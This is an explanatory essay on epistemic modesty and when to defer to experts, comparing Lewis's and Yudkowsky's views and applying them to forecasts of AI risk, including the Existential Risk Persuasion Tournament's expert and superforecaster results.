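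Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should meet in the middle even if they can't talk and learn only each other's credences. He concedes in a note that straight averaging doesn't quite work, but he expects a more exact rule to give effectively the same results. The results can be quite different when the two have separate evidence. If both had started at 0.5 and examined independent evidence, credences of 0.8 and 0.4 would combine to about 0.73, whereas averaging gives 0.6.

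### The Bank of Japan and 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, begins by asking where anybody has an incentive to get things right. He doesn't expect to outguess the price of Microsoft shares, because anyone who spotted an error could make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading would correct the price. But he believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors would earn no bonus for fixing this, and outsiders who saw the mistake could neither profit from it nor correct it, so it could last for years. Scott Alexander's review compared the book to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil, with the market's invisible hand in God's place.

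In 2013, under a new governor, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real growth then reached 2.3 per cent, and takes this as support for his view. One reader replied that Japan's earlier record was not so bad. From 1992 to 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year, against 2.0 per cent in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6 per cent. Later events did not clearly vindicate him either. The bank had promised 2 per cent inflation within about two years, but inflation did not stay at that level until 2022, when prices were rising worldwide.

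Yudkowsky's other example is his spouse's severe seasonal depression, which a small lightbox had not helped but a stay in sunny Chile had. He found no published study of using far more light at home, and he didn't assume that researchers would have tried it. He spent about $600 putting up 130 LED bulbs. The symptoms mostly went away in the first winter, and partly in the second, with fewer lights. Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. In 2022 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues published a small trial that randomly assigned 62 patients to a very brightly lit room or a standard lightbox. The idea was worth testing, but both groups improved by similar amounts, so the trial did not show that it works better than the usual treatment.

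Neither example requires much immodesty. Ben Bernanke and other prominent economists had criticised the Bank of Japan, so someone who deferred to economists outside the bank might have agreed with Yudkowsky. And $600 is a reasonable price for a one-in-ten chance of relieving a crippling illness, so a modest person could buy the bulbs while expecting them to fail.

Yudkowsky thinks most people will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, and will find a better solution to a problem of their own about once a year. Much more often, they can pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it.

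### "How are you better?"

Lewis puts this question to anyone who rejects a group of experts as biased. Ideology may distort economics, but amateur economists have ideologies too, and they know less. Bad incentives also rarely make a group's views completely independent of the truth. A drug company wants favourable trial results, but these are easier to get if the drug works. Even if one group is hopeless, another group, such as careful outsiders who have thought about the subject for years, may still know more than you do.

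Lewis accepts that expertise has gaps. Public health experts, for example, know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. He thinks it can still take a lot of work to catch up with the few who do know about nicotine.

Lewis argues that most mavericks whom experts ridiculed were wrong, although everyone can name some who were right. He thinks even the best contrarians are right more often than chance but less than half the time. Suppose experts are wrong in 5 per cent of the cases where an amateur challenges them, and one gifted contrarian is right in 25 per cent of her challenges. Her objections deserve serious attention, but even she should expect the experts to be right. Lewis offers no tally of successes and failures, so his claim rests on his impressions.

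### Rule M

Yudkowsky objects to estimating one's own accuracy from a broad average when one has more specific evidence about oneself. Probability theory requires people to take all relevant evidence into account. If a woman has studied common biases, practised avoiding them and seen her results improve, she should ask how accurate people with that record are. The usual objection is that a crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky answers that a determined crackpot can misuse any rule, so discarding evidence to stop him only makes careful people less accurate.

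He then states the principle he thinks modest people rely on, which he calls Rule M. If you belong to a broad class, such as people who believe they reason better than average, Rule M requires you to assume that you are wrong as often as the average member. You may not consider what distinguishes you from the other members, most of whom also consider themselves exceptions.

Yudkowsky argues that epistemic modesty leads to absurd conclusions. Most people believe in God, so an atheist who considers everyone's judgement equally reliable should adopt roughly the world's average credence in God, perhaps 80 per cent. When Yudkowsky put this to a defender of modesty, the man replied, "Just no." But anyone who thinks they may reject the average view about God also thinks they may sometimes overrule a majority.

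Under Rule M, the first superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because many patients in psychiatric wards have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human, and all of them have been wrong. You would also have to give yourself about a one-third chance of being asleep now, since dreamers often think they are awake. That figure counts all sleep as dreaming, but a lower one would be absurd too.

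These examples defeat Rule M, but Lewis defends a different rule, which weights people by their reliability, and a dreamer is not the peer of someone who is awake. Lewis's credence in God is about 0.1. He discounts the number of believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and he notes that more intelligent and better informed people tend to be atheists. He keeps his credence above zero because some people whose judgement he respects are religious.

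Lewis and Yudkowsky still disagree about which facts about oneself should count. Lewis is suspicious of any reason for self-trust that would not persuade an outsider, while Yudkowsky accepts private evidence that a crackpot could also claim to have. Elga's rule offers a way to decide which facts count, by allowing any evidence about reliability except the disputed reasoning itself. Under this rule, a record of accurate predictions counts, and so does feeling unusually sure of an answer if people who feel that sure are usually right, though this gives no advantage over a peer who feels just as sure. Having taken a course on cognitive biases counts to the extent that such courses make people more accurate.

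### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky disagreed with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the time or money they can't recover. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local LessWrong groups, while Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise a session. She listened to his reasons and still disagreed, but he went ahead. The script took two months of work, and it failed miserably when an experienced group leader read it out.

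Yudkowsky already knew that Salamon was often right, but he was surprised to find that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. He now hesitates to disagree with her, especially once she has heard his reasons. That situation nearly meets Aumann's conditions, since both know that they disagree and why.

He argues that modesty would not have helped, because an outsider would have considered him the more accomplished teacher of rationality. This is a good objection to deferring to reputation, but the episode supports giving peers' opinions equal weight better than he allows. If he had given Salamon's opinion the same weight as his own, he would have thought her plan about as likely to be right as his, and it was much easier to try.

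Yudkowsky also explains modesty's appeal psychologically, though he deliberately does so only after arguing against it. He thinks some people fear failure so much that they rule out anything they might fail at. Others treat an ambitious plan as impudent because the person proposing it lacks the status to attempt it. Both groups sound servile rather than humble. His evidence comes mostly from his own conversations, and he says about 90 per cent of the advice he gives in them is to be less underconfident.

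Lewis says he objects to people who announce the solution to a famous problem without knowing the basics, and that his complaint has nothing to do with status. One reader of the book added that incentives mostly favour overconfidence, because employers and followers reward people who seem sure of themselves. Some people are probably modest out of fear but, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, this would not show that modesty is mistaken.

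### Who picks the experts?

Lewis's practical advice is to find the relevant experts and believe what they agree on, but someone has to decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would generally have denied that a vastly more powerful explosive was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have predicted one. Similarly, most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists. Lewis gives the specialists less weight because believers may be more likely to choose that field. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how a group came to hold its opinions, much like Yudkowsky's judgement about the Bank of Japan.

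Lewis admits that such choices look increasingly like taking the inside view, which means judging a question by its particular details. These choices also leave room to fudge the answer. He suggests checking whether one group changed its mind after talking to the other, or which group a well-informed third party believed. The American and German governments both took the physicists seriously. But the physicists' work was secret, so an ordinary person at the time could not have made these checks.

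Lewis recommends low confidence in every answer when experts remain divided. On many political and philosophical questions, this would leave people with few convictions. Elga denies that the equal weight view leads to this. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither regards the other as a peer on the subject. This lets them keep their convictions, but it also lets each side discount the other because of earlier disagreements that nobody has settled.

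### Should modest people give up modesty?

Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it must become less confident in it. Suppose a supporter has a credence of 0.9 in the view and nine peers each have a credence of 0.2. If she follows the view once by averaging all ten credences, hers falls to 0.27, and she now thinks the view is probably false.

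Lewis concedes that few people, even among philosophers who study knowledge, share his strong version of modesty. He suggests that his opponents may mean only that people are entitled to keep their opinions, not that doing so makes them more accurate. He also notes that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and that this objection concerns whether to believe in modesty, not whether it is true. He concludes that people should be modest about everything except the rules of modesty.

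It is awkward for Lewis to hold a minority opinion on a question that has its own experts, because he demands that amateurs explain why they are exceptions. The view that peers' opinions should never matter avoids this self-defeat, but it is much less plausible. If you think the rubbish collection is on Thursday and see all your neighbours' bins out on Tuesday, you should at least reconsider. Self-defeat is therefore a serious problem for strong modesty as a universal rule, but a weaker reason to ignore your peers.

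### Do forecasting tournaments settle it?

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, has funded several, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied the results. A reader of Yudkowsky's chapter suggested that he enter one to test his approach, and argued that a careful combination of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual, which seems to favour modesty.

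Another reader answered that superforecasters outperform the average participant year after year, so people can know they are better than most others. The first replied that modesty had never required treating everyone as equal. He said superforecasters should still defer to one another but mostly ignore other participants, whose predictions Tetlock had described to him as 10 to 30 times less useful. Yudkowsky himself cites Tetlock's finding that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. This finding fits both sides' views, because people can update on their peers' opinions or on their own study of the question.

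The readers also disagreed about extremising, which means moving an average forecast further from 0.5. This improves the combined forecasts of ordinary participants, probably because averaging undercounts their separate evidence, as it did for the two people at 0.7. But it makes superforecasters' combined forecasts worse. The defender of modesty inferred that superforecasters had already added other people's information to their own. They might equally have ignored everyone else and reached confident forecasts alone. To find out, researchers could record forecasts before and after participants see each other's numbers, and check whether those who move further towards their peers become more accurate.

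## How should you decide whom to trust, especially about AI?

To weigh other people's opinions against your own, you need to know how strongly you hold yours. Julia Galef, who writes and podcasts about reasoning, takes up this problem in her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*. In her metaphor, a soldier defends his beliefs, asking whether he *can* believe a claim he likes and whether he *must* believe one he dislikes. A scout wants an accurate map, so she would rather learn that a bridge is down than keep believing it is standing.

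### How sure are you, really?

Galef distinguishes two kinds of confidence. Epistemic confidence is how sure someone is that a claim is true. Social confidence is self-assurance, such as speaking up and sounding at ease. Jeff Bezos showed plenty of social confidence when raising money for Amazon, but he told early investors there was about a 70 per cent chance they would lose their whole investment. Galef wants people to match their epistemic confidence to the evidence and keep their social confidence. Someone who says 60 per cent to seem humble when their evidence supports 95 is being inaccurate.

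Galef recommends the equivalent-bet test, adapted from the decision analyst Douglas Hubbard, for finding out what one's credence is. Suppose Mary says she is 95 per cent sure that a restaurant opens on Mondays. She is offered a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the restaurant is open on Monday, and the other pays $1,000 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 95 of them red. If she would rather draw a ball, her credence is below 0.95. If she prefers the restaurant bet when only 70 balls are red, her credence is above 0.7. If she has no preference when 80 are red, it is about 0.8. The test doesn't show whether she should be that sure. To find out, she would have to record many credences and check whether about 80 per cent of the claims she rates at 0.8 turn out to be true.

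Galef's evidence is uneven. She cites research on particular points, including a study in which observers judged students' competence largely by their social confidence and hardly at all by how certain they claimed to be. Much of the rest is stories about people who reasoned well and succeeded. Founders who gave themselves a 30 per cent chance and then failed are harder to find, so Bezos's example shows only that someone can give honest odds and still succeed. Galef offers no experiment that tests whether training people to think like scouts improves their decisions.

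### When a hundred people are worth four

A well-calibrated person still has to decide how much to trust everybody else. Lewis argues that the case for averaging gets stronger as the group grows. Suppose people are guessing how many sweets are in a jar, and a typical guess is off by 200. If their errors are independent, the high and low guesses partly cancel out. Averaging *n* guesses then divides the typical error by the square root of *n*, so the average of 100 guesses is typically off by 20.

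On most public questions, people's errors are correlated because they read the same things and talk to each other. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* people is the typical individual error multiplied by the square root of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. With a correlation of 0.25 and 100 people, that square root is about 0.51, so averaging reduces a typical individual error of 200 to about 101, roughly what four people with independent errors would achieve. Adding more people could not bring it below 100.

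One outsider can therefore improve the combined guess more than any number of additional insiders. Suppose she guesses no better than the insiders, but her errors are unrelated to theirs. Giving her guess about a fifth of the weight reduces the typical error to about 91. Even an outsider who is typically off by 400 would bring the error slightly below 100 if her guess got about 6 per cent of the weight.

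Deference can create correlated errors. Lewis returns to Adam and Beatrice, who had credences of 0.8 and 0.4 that a tree was an oak, and adds Charlie, whose own credence is 0.4. The average of the three is 0.53. Suppose, however, that Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 in deference to Adam, and Charlie hears only her new figure. He averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6. Adam's opinion now makes up half of Charlie's average and Beatrice's own reading of the evidence only a sixth, when each should have made up a third.

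Adding more people doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose 97 others arrive one at a time, each with a private credence of 0.4, and each announces the average of their own credence and everything announced so far. They will all announce 0.6. The private credences of all 100 people average about 0.40, but a newcomer would see 99 people agreeing on 0.6.

Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences. One is an independent impression, based only on a person's own reading of the evidence. The other is the credence they act on after considering what everyone else thinks. Beatrice can report 0.4 as her impression while betting at 0.6, and Charlie can then average correctly. This prevents double counting, but it doesn't make the impressions fully independent, because two people who learned about a subject from the same essays may share mistakes.

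Keeping two credences also helps answer the objection that modesty is free-riding. If everyone deferred, nobody would examine the evidence, and a mistaken consensus would last indefinitely. Lewis replies that a researcher can develop an unpopular theory and argue for it while believing that the consensus is probably right, because a field benefits when many people explore different ideas, even if most of those ideas fail. The economist Scott Sumner says he argues for his own view of macroeconomics but thinks that a dictator, even if it were him, should follow the consensus. Lewis concedes that many people may be unable to spend their careers on an idea they expect to fail, and that pioneering researchers may need some overconfidence.

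### What to believe and what to work on

Effective altruists choose careers and donations partly because of arguments about AI that few of them have time to check. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) describes how he first came to believe in AI safety research. He accepted that AI far more capable than people would matter enormously and that it was unclear what goal to give it, so research on that problem seemed worthwhile. Later he noticed that he had skipped several steps, such as asking whether useful research was possible before knowing how such a system would work.

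Shlegeris compares this to writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can type "sorry", and Lean will accept that step and check the rest. He suggests treating beliefs the same way. You can trust the philosopher Nick Bostrom on one step of the argument, as long as you remember that you did, because you then know what kind of news should change your mind. He wants a community in which people can act on arguments they haven't fully checked, and can also say when a step doesn't convince them.

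Shlegeris also thinks that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that the opposite is true wherever the whole community is wrong, and that nobody inside it would notice. Experienced members may each make smaller errors but share more of them, as in the jar example.

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda recalls that the advice to think for himself almost drove him out of the field. He believed he had to work out whether AI was dangerous and which research would help before he graduated. He now doubts that forming his own views makes his beliefs much more accurate, since he can easily find people who are cleverer and have thought about a problem for longer. On biosecurity, for instance, he happily defers to Lewis. He forms his own views mainly because they motivate him and improve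 his research.

Nanda imagines a field of ten good researchers who all believe different things. An outsider should give each a credence of 0.1. But if she spends a tenth of her time on each person's approach, she will probably get nowhere with any of them. Nanda thinks she will achieve more by picking one researcher at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on that approach. She can still give it a credence of 0.1. He mostly defers to others on big decisions, such as which job to take. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that people exploring new ideas should defer mainly about what is worth investigating, and much less about what is true.

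Nanda decides whom to trust by asking whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. Forecasts of human extinction do very badly on this test, because no one would survive to learn from a correct one.

### Does Yudkowsky deserve extra weight?

Because there is no feedback on extinction itself, people look at how a forecaster's other predictions turned out. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, was almost certain to kill everyone. The essay had a large effect on readers, although it contained few new arguments. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, responded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has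 thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

He gave several examples of what he considers overconfidence by Yudkowsky. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers in a basement having a key insight and creating an AI that would rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

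Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these cases. A list of one person's failures can't show that he fails more often than his colleagues, and Garfinkel later accepted that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference. He still thinks that the record shows a bias towards dramatic, confident predictions and that the nanotechnology forecast is strikingly similar to the one about AI.

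Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the debate with Hanson. In a published conversation with Ngo, he says his main failure was letting an audience that took Hanson's arguments seriously influence him. He concentrated on answering Hanson and overlooked a duller possibility, that AI would improve quickly because people ran it on far more hardware. Yudkowsky's diagnosis of too little independence is compatible with Garfinkel's of too much confidence, because a person can be overconfident in his answer while letting other people choose the question.

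In reply to Garfinkel, Ngo argued that making big claims early in a new field leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly made no such claims. Even after adjusting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, he would give Yudkowsky's general outlook more weight than almost anyone else's. He also warned that judging people by their public statements rewards those who have already deferred. If others then defer to them, original thinkers lose influence and double counting gets worse. Garfinkel answered that having an idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of it. For example, the first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously may not be the most reliable judge of whether it is true.

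Ngo thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact credences mattered less. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. If the chance is that high, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50 per cent. A funder choosing between AI and biosecurity therefore has to take a position on how likely doom is.

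Ngo answered that the funder should give each worldview a share of the budget and look for a compromise between the policies they recommend. That way, nobody can gain a bigger share just by announcing a more extreme credence. Shah thought this was reasonable, but pointed out that somebody still has to set the shares, and that cutting Yudkowsky's from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of the money. Ngo wanted to base the shares on how well each person's past advice would have worked. Shah agreed that this would be better in principle but thought it too hard to measure, so he would also look at how accurate people's beliefs had been.

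### Who are the experts on AI risk?

Machine-learning researchers know the technology best. Safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments for catastrophe. Superforecasters, who have the best results in forecasting tournaments, have shown they can put accurate probabilities on events a year or two away. These groups disagree, so deferring to "the experts" requires choosing among them.

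In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the safety arguments may convince people, or people who are already worried may seek them out. Lewis faced the same difficulty with philosophers of religion. Researchers could investigate whether the arguments convince people by asking a random sample of machine-learning researchers to study them and measuring their concern before and after.

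The most thorough comparison of experts and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and the institute also published figures for AI alone. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

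| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two sides hardly changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already thought, and that they had little reason to fear embarrassment over forecasts for the distant future. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Several participants offered more ordinary explanations, such as slow written exchanges and a heavy workload.

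The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so some of their agreement may come from shared sources. The wording of such questions can also greatly affect the answers. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent if the question used percentages and about 1 in 15 million if it used odds. Wording probably sways experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

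### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
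| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are separate tests. If they are, multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives odds of about 65 to 1. But forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and all four results reflect the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in large language models. Counting them as a single test gives odds of about 2.5 to 1.

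The experts also expected more change than the superforecasters in green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect more from new technology in general, which would make them look good on AI whether or not they understood it better. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

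Some other evidence suggests that specialists are better guides to AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks at first. By the second year the researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. It is therefore reasonable to give specialists more weight when forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next few years.

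It is much less clear that this extends to extinction. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Most of the dispute is about what advanced AI would do and whether people could stop it, rather than the speed of progress, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either question. Among the participants who answered a survey after the tournament, the experts' median tournament forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been 2 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.225 per cent, a ninefold difference. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human labour cheaply, would exist by 2070, their medians for human extinction by 2100 were 6 per cent and 1 per cent, still a sixfold difference.

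A later study looked for questions that would settle the matter sooner. Its worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and its sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel in which both groups now repeatedly answer some of the same questions, which should at least show which group moves towards the other as AI advances.

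Some decisions don't require choosing between the groups. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was very unlikely but still considered work on AI risk the best use of additional effort. The groups did not agree on every budget. When the institute asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world not yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.
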